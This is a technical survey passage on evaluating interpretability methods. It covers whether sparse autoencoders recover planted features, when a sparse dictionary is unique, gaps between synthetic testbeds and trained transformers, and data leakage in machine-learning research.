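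Both dictionaries (sets of directions) reconstruct every input exactly. The planted one needs two active latents with a value of 1 each, so L0 is 2 and the L1 cost, the sum of the latents, is also 2. The dictionary of pairs needs one latent with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, so L0 is 1 and the L1 cost is 1.41. By the criteria used to train SAEs, the pairs are better. But their similarities to the planted directions are:

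| Learned direction | Blue | Red | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Red square | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Red circle | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

Every one-to-one matching that avoids pairs with zero similarity gives an MCC of 0.71. An SAE that learned blue, red and square exactly, but had a useless fourth latent, would score at least 0.75 even though it would get every circle wrong.

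A program that picks one of two colors and one of two shapes produces exactly the same data as a program that picks one of the four resulting pictures, so no method can determine from the data alone which program generated it.

### Composed features in a toy model

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, trained a toy superposition model to compress two colors and two shapes into two hidden dimensions, then trained SAEs on its hidden activations. The model stored the two colors as opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes as opposite directions along another.

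When the color and shape in each input were equally strong, the SAEs mostly learned directions between the axes, which correspond to color-shape pairs. In the comments, a reader worked out that pairs have a lower L1 penalty than separate colors and shapes. One of the researchers conceded that the true features of this dataset were not the ones he had meant to plant.

In a second dataset, the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, so no single latent could represent an input. The SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. The L1 cost explains this too. If the color has strength $\alpha$ and the shape has strength $\beta$, and the axes are perpendicular, the planted directions cost $\alpha + \beta$. The diagonals also reconstruct the input exactly with two latents, at a cost of

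$$\frac{\alpha + \beta}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{\lvert \alpha - \beta \rvert}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,\max(\alpha, \beta)$$

This averages 0.94, against 1 for the planted directions.

In the second dataset, the points fill a square whose sides are parallel to the planted axes. A method that assumes the coordinates are statistically independent could identify those axes, but the SAE's loss favors a different answer. Another reader argued that learning the diagonals was a success because the activations contain no trace of the planted axes, which goes too far for this dataset.

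Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of inputs contained only a color or only a shape. Some SAEs found the planted directions, but not reliably. The planted directions have a lower average penalty on this data (0.63 against 0.77), so the remaining failures seem to come from training. By the same calculation, the planted directions have the lower penalty once about 22% of inputs contain a single feature.

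### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which only one sparse dictionary fits. Let the planted directions be the columns of a matrix $A$, and let each data point be $Aa$, where the vector $a$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, require two things:

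1. Different sparse vectors must give different data points. That is, if $Aa_1 = Aa_2$ and both vectors have at most $k$ non-zero entries, then $a_1 = a_2$. This is the *spark condition*.
2. Every set of $k$ features must occur together at least $k + 1$ times, with strengths drawn at random.

Any dictionary of the same size that represents each data point with at most $k$ active directions must then match the planted one, except possibly in the order and scaling of its columns.

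The example with fixed strengths meets the first condition for $k = 2$ because its directions are orthogonal. It fails the second in two ways, since strengths never vary and blue never occurs with red. Only the fixed strengths matter, because Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) proved in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that not every combination has to occur. It is enough that every feature belongs to the same number of the combinations that do occur, and that the combinations containing a given feature share no other feature. Blue square and blue circle share only blue, so the colors and shapes qualify.

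Varying the strengths would therefore make the planted dictionary unique. Their theorem requires seven examples of each combination, no two with the same ratio of color to shape, for a total of 28. The result also tolerates a little noise and an SAE that is slightly too wide. With five latents, at least three of the four planted directions must still appear.

Anders and colleagues still got pairs when they varied the strengths because their activation space had only two dimensions, while the original example has four. Any two directions that aren't parallel can represent every point in a plane, so the spark condition fails in their setup.

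These theorems concern the number of active latents, but an L1 penalty can favor a different decomposition. With independent strengths in four dimensions, the planted directions have the lowest L1 penalty of any four that reconstruct the data. But an ideal coder with eight latents could add one for each of the four pairs, represent the shared part of each input with a pair latent and the rest with a single-feature latent, and lower the average penalty from 1 to 0.80. An ordinary SAE encoder can't compute this code exactly, but the calculation shows why an L1 penalty favors learning combinations more in a wider SAE.

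### Which testbeds meet the conditions

Small planted-feature tests can easily meet Hillar and Sommer's conditions for a unique decomposition. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which argues for making SAEs more consistent, planted 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. Its 50,000 samples give about 89 examples of each of the 560 possible sets of three, and the conditions require only four. TopK SAEs reached an MCC of 0.97 and standard SAEs 0.63. The lower score can't be explained by a second dictionary with three active directions, because none exists. Part of the gap may come from the planted strengths being Gaussian, since ReLU latents can't represent negative values.

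A synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues also shows the difference between failed training and a valid alternative decomposition. They planted 3,200 equally common features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE as many latents as features. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none and explained about 67% of the variance. The planted directions with their correct strengths explain all of the variance, so these three SAEs had not found an equally good description.

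Trained toy superposition models often violate the spark condition because they store some pairs of features in opposite directions, so the two features cancel when equally active. Multiple correct decompositions have been documented to affect scores in the two-dimensional color and shape model.

For SynthSAEBench the verdict is *possible*. With 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active features, its nearly random directions should easily satisfy the spark condition. Its trees break the other requirement, since every combination that contains "dog" also contains "animal". Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give an identity that shows the consequence. If feature $j$ fires only when its parent $i$ does, then for any $\lambda \geq 0$

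$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

where $z$ is a feature's strength and $a$ its direction. Both sides have the same active features and the same sum. With $\lambda = 1$ and orthogonal directions of length 1, the child's direction has a similarity of only 0.71 to the planted one, but it still fires on exactly the right inputs. F1 would be perfect and MCC would not. Small negative values of $\lambda$ work too, and give the partial absorption described earlier. An L1 penalty distinguishes between these solutions, but a TopK SAE has no such penalty.

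The SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend are also too narrow for the uniqueness theorems, which assume at least as many latents as features. For narrow SAEs, Peng and colleagues prove that if features vary enough and no feature always accompanies another, a nearly optimal SAE with $m$ latents recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all features after the $m$ most common. In SynthSAEBench, the 12,288 features after the first 4,096 each have an intended frequency of at least 0.0005, so their combined frequency is more than 6. The most common feature has a frequency of only 0.4, so even with a constant of 1, the theorem wouldn't guarantee that any feature is recovered. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than their theorem guarantees, so the lack of a guarantee here is a limitation of the proof and isn't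 evidence that recovery is impossible.

### Disagreement between SAEs on real models

The features an SAE learns from a language model depend on the random seed, so either there is no clearly best solution or training does not reliably find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents in Pythia-160M and 30% of their 131,072 latents in Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds in Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run, and some of these had accurate descriptions.

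Other studies report more agreement. Song and colleagues found an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched latents of TopK SAEs on language models. But an average that high is possible even with many poor matches, for example if 70% of latents matched at 0.95 and the rest at 0.45.

Unfinished training explains some of the disagreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that strictly matched rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, while reconstruction was close to the reference's throughout. They also proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features, but only by assuming that the best solution is unique and that training finds it.

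In other cases, different seeds seem to divide the same region of activation space differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable latents of different runs lay in nearly the same subspace, but its effective dimension was about 60% of that of the whole space, so considerable overlap would occur by chance. Better evidence is that a classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one run did almost as well on other runs. When the researchers planted features confined to a low-dimensional subspace, SAEs again recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

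Agreement between seeds also doesn't show that an answer is the planted one. Nearly all the SAEs trained on Anders and colleagues' second dataset agreed on the pairs.

Changing an SAE's width also changes its latents. Earlier researchers had seen a latent for base64 text split into three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues studied this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others duplicated existing latents, and some of those resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

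To break down an SAE's latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on its 49,152 decoder directions. The second SAE rewrote a latent for Albert Einstein as a combination that included scientists, famous people and Germany. These decompositions explained 55% of the variance in the directions. They conclude that latents in large SAEs are often not atomic. Another reading is that the model has an Einstein feature whose direction resembles those of related concepts, and that the unexplained variance contains what is specific to Einstein. The decomposition alone can't show which reading is correct.

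Peng and colleagues argue for a stable underlying set of features. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas principal components shared at most 15%. A latent for words starting with "a" became less accurate as SAEs grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that overly strict sparsity caused the feature to split.

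By default, Peng and colleagues count a similarity of 0.7 as a match, as Paulo and Belrose's study does. A color-shape pair has a similarity of 0.707 to its color, so at this threshold the dictionary of pairs would count as a complete match for the planted dictionary. Peng and colleagues also report other thresholds and matched principal components by the same rule, so a lenient cutoff alone doesn't explain their result. Still, a stricter cutoff is needed to distinguish a feature from a two-part combination.

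### Circuits with many valid explanations

A neuron that holds the sum of two binary inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If 1 and 2 both count as "true", the neuron computes OR. If only 2 does, it computes AND. Either reading is acceptable as long as the later neurons are consistent with it.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that each gave the right answer on their own, and each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average. They then took two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect mappings, including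 some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

These counts probably overstate the problem for richer tasks. XOR has only four distinct inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline leveled off after four gates. Some circuits may also differ only by harmless extra connections. But the perfect mappings passed a test that many researchers treat as strong evidence for an explanation, and at most one of two incompatible algorithms can be a benchmark's correct answer.

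In a compiled transformer, the source program is a correct account by construction, but it need not be the only one. A program that computes the fraction of tokens that are x could also be described as marking the tokens that are *not* x, averaging those marks and subtracting the result from 1. A grader should accept this description, since it only relabels the intermediate values. Counting the x's and then dividing by the number of tokens would give the same output, but that account includes a stored count that the network doesn't contain. Inspecting or changing the intermediate values would reveal the difference.

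The location of a compiled circuit is much less ambiguous because unused components have zero weights, and InterpBench's training constraint also limits the alternatives. In both testbeds, however, more than one algorithm could still fit the components inside the circuit. A search for such alternatives, like Méloux and colleagues', would be feasible for the smallest models.

### Scoring when several answers are valid

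One remedy is to score up to equivalence, giving full credit to every answer that differs from the planted one only in ways the data don't determine. MCC already ignores the order and length of the directions. Its absolute value also ignores their sign, which gives too much credit when two planted features point in opposite directions, because a non-negative latent for one can't represent the other. For planted trees, a metric could ignore how much of the parent's direction a child's latent contains. For features confined to a subspace, it could compare subspaces.

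A looser metric also accepts more bad answers. In the color-shape example, any four random directions in the four-dimensional space would almost certainly span all of it and get a perfect subspace score. The four color-shape pairs describe the data far better but would score lower, because they span only three dimensions (blue square plus red circle equals blue circle plus red square).

Scoring by intervention tests whether changing the learned parts has the same effect as changing the planted ones. To turn a blue square red, one can switch "blue" off and "red" on, or replace "blue square" with "red square". Both work, so both dictionaries would get credit. This kind of scoring requires a network that uses the representation, and SynthSAEBench doesn't have one. Méloux and colleagues' 159 mappings also show that an explanation can pass a demanding set of interventions without being unique.

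Benchmark designers could instead prove that the planted answer is unique before releasing the data. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem gives conditions they can check for a particular dataset. In general, though, deciding whether a dictionary satisfies the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for large cases. The number of samples that is enough to guarantee uniqueness also grows quickly, and for SynthSAEBench it would exceed $10^{100}$. Designing data to meet the theorem's conditions could also mean removing the hierarchies that made the benchmark realistic.

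The cheapest remedy is to report the planted solution's own loss next to that of the trained SAE. For the examples above, where both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, only the L1 cost differs:

| Data | Planted directions | Pairs or diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strengths | 2 | 1.41 |
| Two dimensions, independent strengths | 1 | 0.94 |
| The same, with 75% single features | 0.63 | 0.77 |

If the trained SAE has a lower loss than the planted solution, as in the first two rows, more training won't recover the planted features, and the objective has to change. If its loss is higher, training has failed. Similar losses with a low MCC suggest that several decompositions are about equally good. The planted solution's loss should be measured with an encoder the SAE could have, since the SAE's encoder may be unable to compute the exact planted strengths. One can get such an encoder by fixing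 the decoder to the planted directions and training only the encoder.

### The case for the planted answer

One can object that the generator used colors and shapes, so a method that returns color-shape pairs has missed how the data was made. Anders made this objection in reply to readers who called the pairs a success. The lower-bound argument supports him, because an SAE that misses known features in a toy model is unlikely to find the features in a language model.

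The planted description also has practical advantages over the pairs. Both need four directions in the two-by-two example, but with 100 colors and 100 shapes, the pairs need 10,000 directions and the planted description needs only 200. It also extends to new combinations. If red circles never occurred in training, an SAE that had learned the four separate color and shape directions could still represent one, but an SAE with latents only for the other three pairs could not. It would have to add blue circle and red square and then subtract blue square, and latents can't be negative. Peng and colleagues describe a similar pressure on vocabularies. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could manage with one word for both, until they needed to describe a tree on its own.

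These are good reasons to prefer the planted answer, but each depends on information beyond the original data, such as a larger set of colors or a combination held back for testing. If a benchmark includes that information, it is fair to score the pairs as wrong. A compiled transformer contains such information, because its later layers read the intermediate values that the program defines. But if a benchmark consists only of activation vectors, and two generators would produce them equally often, knowing which one the designer ran is no reason to prefer its answer. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if its purpose is to predict or control a network. On that view, a dictionary of pairs is adequate for recognizing the four pictures, but not if a fifth may appear.

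## Structure of trained transformers that testbeds leave out

A method that scores well on synthetic data can fail on a language model because of something the generator leaves out, even if the planted answer is unique and the metric is sound. Suppose a method is good at reducing average squared error, and the synthetic activation vectors are all about the same length, so each counts about equally in the average. If one real vector in a hundred is a thousand times longer than the rest, the average depends almost entirely on those few vectors, and the method can neglect the others. Similar problems have arisen in functional brain imaging, where real noise is correlated over longer distances than standard tests assumed, and in single-cell biology, where simulators struggle to reproduce differences between batches of cells.

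### A compiled program, step by step

Compiled transformers leave out the most. The program that computes what fraction of tokens so far are the letter x has three lines. The first compares each token with x. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the results of the first line over the selected positions. Lindner and colleagues' compiler, Tracr, turns this into weights in six steps:

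1. Draw a graph of the program's operations, from the input to the output.
2. Work out which values each operation can produce.
3. Translate each operation separately. Operations on a single position become feed-forward sub-layers, and selecting and averaging become an attention head.
4. Assign the parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own coordinates in the activation vector.
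6. Write the weight matrices.

The resulting activation vector has 14 coordinates. Twelve describe the input, including the token, its position and a constant 1. The other two hold the program's variables, which for the input "x a c x" take these values:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first feed-forward sub-layer: is this an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the second attention sub-layer: fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

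The attention head multiplies its scores by 100, so it splits its attention almost equally among the selected positions and gives almost none to the others. The compiler also requires a special token at the start of every sequence, which a head can attend to when it selects nothing else.

This network has no layer normalization and no superposition. Its attention heads either select a position or ignore it, whereas trained heads often spread their attention unevenly across positions. It outputs one definite value, so it can't contain components that make some next tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, as circuits in language models often do. Most of its weights are zero, and it performs only one task.

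Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the activation vector into fewer dimensions. The x-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the uncompressed network. It had apparently replaced a group of coordinates, one for each target position, with a single number. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the network exactly.

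### How InterpBench trains a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues train most of InterpBench's networks to imitate compiled ones. Their method, strict interchange intervention training, alternates between three goals, which the x-counting program illustrates:

1. *Match the circuit under intervention.* While the network reads "x a c x", replace the activity of the component that detects x's with its activity on "a x x x". The output should become 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, as it would in the compiled network.
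2. *Ignore everything else.* Make the same kind of replacement in a component outside the circuit. The output should remain 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.
3. *Get the right answer* without any intervention.

The second goal makes the training strict. Networks trained with an earlier version, which lacked this goal, also used components outside the intended circuit.

InterpBench has 86 networks, 85 of which are based on compiled programs. The other has a simplified circuit for the Mary and John task. In that circuit, one step finds the repeated name, the next passes it on, and the last raises the score of every other name.

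To measure realism, Gupta and colleagues trained "natural" transformers on the same small tasks without constraining their circuits. For the x-counting program, they compared the networks' weight distributions using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence between the natural network and the InterpBench network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 between the natural network and the compiled one. They also ran ACDC, which automatically discards connections with little effect on the output, at various thresholds. They then replaced the rejected components' activity with its average and measured each network's accuracy. Across thresholds, the natural networks' accuracy correlated at 0.80 with the InterpBench networks' accuracy and at 0.57 with the compiled networks' accuracy.

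These results show that the networks resemble other small transformers that do one thing, but not that they resemble language models, which do many things at once. Training also left the networks with unusually small gradients, which may disadvantage gradient-based methods.

The ground truth is less certain here than in a compiled network. Replacing one non-circuit component's activity with its average had almost no effect, but setting it to zero sometimes had a large one. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing tokens, zeroing a typical non-circuit component changed the output on 75% of inputs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Averaging all the non-circuit components at once is another severe test. In the x-counting network, whose output is a fraction between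 0 and 1, it left almost no outputs within 0.05 of the original and only 84% within 0.25.

### Massive activations

In most language models, a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first. These *massive activations* can exceed ordinary values by several orders of magnitude. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that one or two early sub-layers add the huge values, later ones leave them nearly unchanged, and a few near the end cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, they appear at the 4th of 64 sub-layers and disappear at the 62nd. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a single input coordinate controls their onset in six models from four families, and argues that another recent explanation holds for only a few models.

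The same tokens often become *attention sinks*, which draw a large share of many heads' attention regardless of the tokens' meaning. Normalization makes their activation vectors nearly constant, so heads can use them as a fixed target. Anyone who treats attention weights as a measure of relevance could conclude that the first token is very important. The start token in a compiled transformer gives heads a similar default target, but without the huge activation values.

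Massive activations badly distort two common measurements of SAEs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. If $w_1$ is PC1's share, the unexplained fraction of variance splits into two parts:

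$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1\,U_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and $U_{\text{total}}$ is roughly $(1 - w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}}$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $1 - w_1$ is about 0.0011. An SAE for that model explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

The second measurement ranks latents by how much worse the model's predictions get when each one is switched off. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in a second SAE trained with another seed, compared with only 19 to 27 expected for 50 random latents. TopK training limits how many latents fire but not how strongly, so it allows many equally good ways to build PC1 from latents that only partly point along it and whose other components cancel out. Switching off one of these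 latents breaks the cancellation and makes predictions much worse, so the latent looks important.

Here too, several decompositions fit equally well, and an L1 penalty mostly resolves the ambiguity. In GPT-2, adding the penalty raised the share of recurring top latents from 6.4% to 94.9% and barely changed sparsity or reconstruction.

How much this matters depends on how researchers prepare the activations. In several published SAE collections, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the total error and the error outside PC1 differed by 5% or less at the median. In the newer Gemma Scope 2, the error outside PC1 was about twice the total.

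Massive activations are an extreme case of *outlier dimensions*, coordinates with much larger values than the rest. Outlier dimensions can mislead simpler methods too. As Delisle and Tan note, Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a few of them dominate the cosine similarity between a model's representations of words.

### Signals that are always on

SAEs are designed on the assumption that most features are absent on most tokens, but some information is relevant at nearly every token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Some tracked the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others were linked to how uncertain the model was about its next token. When the researchers removed the directions of these latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, almost no dense latents appeared. Removing the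 directions of as many non-dense latents did not have this effect. The activations themselves therefore seem to contain dense signals.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains that these pairs arise because an SAE whose latents can't be negative needs two of them to represent a quantity that is always present and can be positive or negative. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative values.

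SynthSAEBench has some common features, but none that can be negative. If it had one, the best available answer would be a pair of latents, one for the feature's positive values and one for its negative values. MCC would penalize this answer because it would count the second latent as a poor match for some unrelated feature.

SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained. With 64 active latents, Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs missed 12% to 33% of the variance outside PC1. In SynthSAEBench, planted features and a constant account for the entire vector, so any error comes from the SAE. In a language model, some of the error could come from structure that a short sum of directions can't capture. Engels and colleagues found that much of the error is linearly predictable from the activations, so it isn't purely random.

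### Layer normalization

Layer normalization rescales each activation vector before a sub-layer or the final output reads it:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Because every component contributes to $\sigma$, removing one changes the scale of all the others. *Direct logit attribution* is a quick way to estimate how much a component raises the score of a particular next token. It holds $\sigma$ fixed, so it leaves out this change in scale.

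In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error by removing normalization from GPT-2 models. They replaced $\sigma$ with a constant in one place at a time and fine-tuned the model after each change. In the original GPT-2 Small, estimates of the attention heads' direct effects were off by 49% on average. Without normalization, the error was zero, and the models' predictions were only slightly worse.

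The same estimate would be exact in any Tracr network, so a perfect score there can't reveal the 49% error. It is therefore *documented* that leaving out normalization can hide an error. But normalization doesn't cause every approximation error. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of interventions, did not become significantly more accurate without normalization.

### Components that oppose one another

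When researchers delete a component from a language model, other components often seem to compensate, which is called *self-repair*. This makes the deleted component look less important than it is. Suppose a component adds 5 points to the right answer's lead, and a later component responds to its output by subtracting 2. Deleting the first component removes both effects, so the lead falls by only 3.

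Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral value (0) to the value for the opposite answer (−1), and measured how much each later component supported the right answer. Its contribution followed a nearly straight line:

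$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 already counteracted the signal in the intact model, so deletion didn't have to activate a backup.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) deleted retrieval heads, which bring information forward from earlier text, and found that backup heads then contributed more. They did not contribute more when the study cut only the retrieval heads' direct input to them. The backup heads' response therefore depends on changes elsewhere in the network, and can't be explained by a single direct connection.

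InterpBench's training largely removes backup behavior. When training 69 of its networks, Gupta and colleagues replaced the activity of a random half of the non-circuit components at once to discourage backups. In InterpBench's version of the Mary and John task, replacing a typical circuit component's activity changed the output 99% of the time. In GPT-2 Small, it did so only 2.8% of the time on average for components in the published circuit, and 0.9% for others (excluding the first feed-forward sub-layer, whose role is unclear). Circuits are therefore much easier to find in InterpBench with methods that look for large effects.

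### Adding one nuisance at a time

Comparing summary statistics can show what a testbed lacks before anyone trains an SAE on it. SynthSAEBench's vectors match the lengths of those in layer 10 of Pythia-160m, but vectors with the same lengths can vary in very different directions. The benchmark's most common feature has a strength of about 5 and should fire on 40% of inputs, so its variance is roughly $5^2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 6$. The total variance is nearly 800, which suggests that the first principal component accounts for only about 1% of it. Delisle and Tan measured 93% in a middle layer of Pythia-160m. The figure may be lower in layer 10, since massive activations usually disappear near the end of a network.

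A difference in statistics doesn't show whether a method's score depends on it. To find out, one can add the missing structure to the testbed, increase it gradually, and leave everything else unchanged:

| Missing structure | What to add | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Massive activations | A very large fixed vector on a few inputs | Explained variance with and without PC1, and MCC |
| Dense signals | A direction with a positive or negative strength on every input | MCC, with opposite latents counted as a pair |
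| Unexplained remainder | Variation that is not a sparse sum of directions | Whether latents for planted features get worse |
| Layer normalization | Rescaling before the output | Error of direct logit attribution |
| Opposing components | A step in the program that subtracts part of an earlier result | Whether a circuit method still finds both steps |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this for superposition by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of planted features the same. Most SAEs explained less variance as superposition increased. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit whatever remains unexplained, explained more variance, but their MCC and F1 fell. These SAEs were using chance overlaps between directions to reduce the error, which would have been hard to see at only one level of superposition.

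Their variations did not include massive activations, so it is only *possible* that these would change the benchmark's ranking of SAEs.

Researchers can also remove a nuisance from a real model. Delisle and Tan subtracted PC1 from the activations, trained SAEs on the rest, and added PC1 back to the output. In the models whose most important latents had been unusually unstable, the share of those latents that recurred across seeds rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In an image model, extra tokens that absorb massive activations cut PC1's share of the variance from 96% to about 4% and nearly closed the gap between the total error and the error outside PC1. Sun and colleagues found that changes to a language model's design can suppress massive activations and attention sinks separately without worsening its predictions. Researchers could therefore test a method on two language models that differ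 mainly in one of these two features.

### Planting a known part in a trained model

Model organisms retain all this structure because they start out as ordinary language models, but only their behavior is known. To know more, Lindner and colleagues suggest compiling part of a network and using it to replace a component of a trained model. They point out that Nanda and colleagues did something similar by hand in 2023, in a small transformer that performs modular addition. Replacing components with idealized versions sometimes improved the transformer's accuracy.

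One could instead add a compiled part to a language model. For example, an added head could compute the fraction of x's and write it along a random direction. An added feed-forward sub-layer could then read that fraction and make a particular word more likely. An interpretability method would have to find this known mechanism among massive activations, dense signals and components that oppose one another.

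Researchers would know the added weights exactly but not their effect, because normalization would rescale the added signal, later components might counteract it, and the model might already count letters in some other way. They would therefore have to vary the planted value and measure how the output changes. They would also have to run the method on the unmodified model to check that it doesn't report the same mechanism there.

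## Data leakage and its forms in interpretability evaluation

Even a realistic testbed inflates a method's scores if it leaks information the method wouldn't have in real use. The best evidence of how much damage leakage can do comes from other sciences that use machine learning.

### Leakage in seventeen fields

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 papers in which researchers reported errors in their own field's use of machine learning. The papers came from 17 fields, including medicine, neuroimaging and computer security. All 22 described leakage, and together they identified 294 affected studies. By May 2024, a running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, with 648 affected studies.

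These counts don't show how common leakage is, because a search for papers about errors will find errors. Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound, since fields use different names for the same mistakes and most reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. Neither list covers interpretability.

The two researchers checked the code themselves for one topic, civil war prediction. Of 124 papers, 12 predicted civil wars, tested their predictions on separate data, and shared everything needed to repeat the work. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the only ones to claim that complex models, such as random forests, beat logistic regression, a much simpler method. The four were Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang (2019), and Kaufman and colleagues (2019).

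The preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) gives the scores before and after correction. The first three rows show AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace, and the last row shows accuracy. In the first two rows, the complex model is the one the study proposed. Every other figure is for the best model of its kind.

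| Study | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 0.990 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

In the last study, simply predicting that each country would repeat the previous year's outcome also had an accuracy of 0.975.

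Over 95% of the values in Muchlinski and colleagues' test data were missing. They filled the gaps with a program that used the training and test data together, including the outcome (war or peace), so the filled-in test values depended partly on the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with one made-up variable that was, on average, one standard deviation higher in cases of war. With no values missing, the best possible rule would be right only 69% of the time. As they deleted more values and filled them in the same way, accuracy rose, although deleting data should make prediction harder.

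Colaresi and Mahmood reused a dataset whose missing values Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in, and so did Wang. Kaufman and colleagues made a different mistake: they gave their models variables that practically contained the answer, such as other databases' counts of ongoing civil wars.

### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage in three groups. The first four types come from failing to separate training and test data, the fifth from giving the model information it shouldn't have, and the last three from testing on data that differ from the data the claim is about. The interpretability examples here are hypothetical.

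| Type | How it could happen in interpretability |
|---|---|
| No test set | Scoring a circuit on the prompts used to find it |
| Preprocessing training and test data together | Normalizing activations with the mean and variance of all prompts |
| Selecting features on training and test data | Choosing the layer or latent with the best test score |
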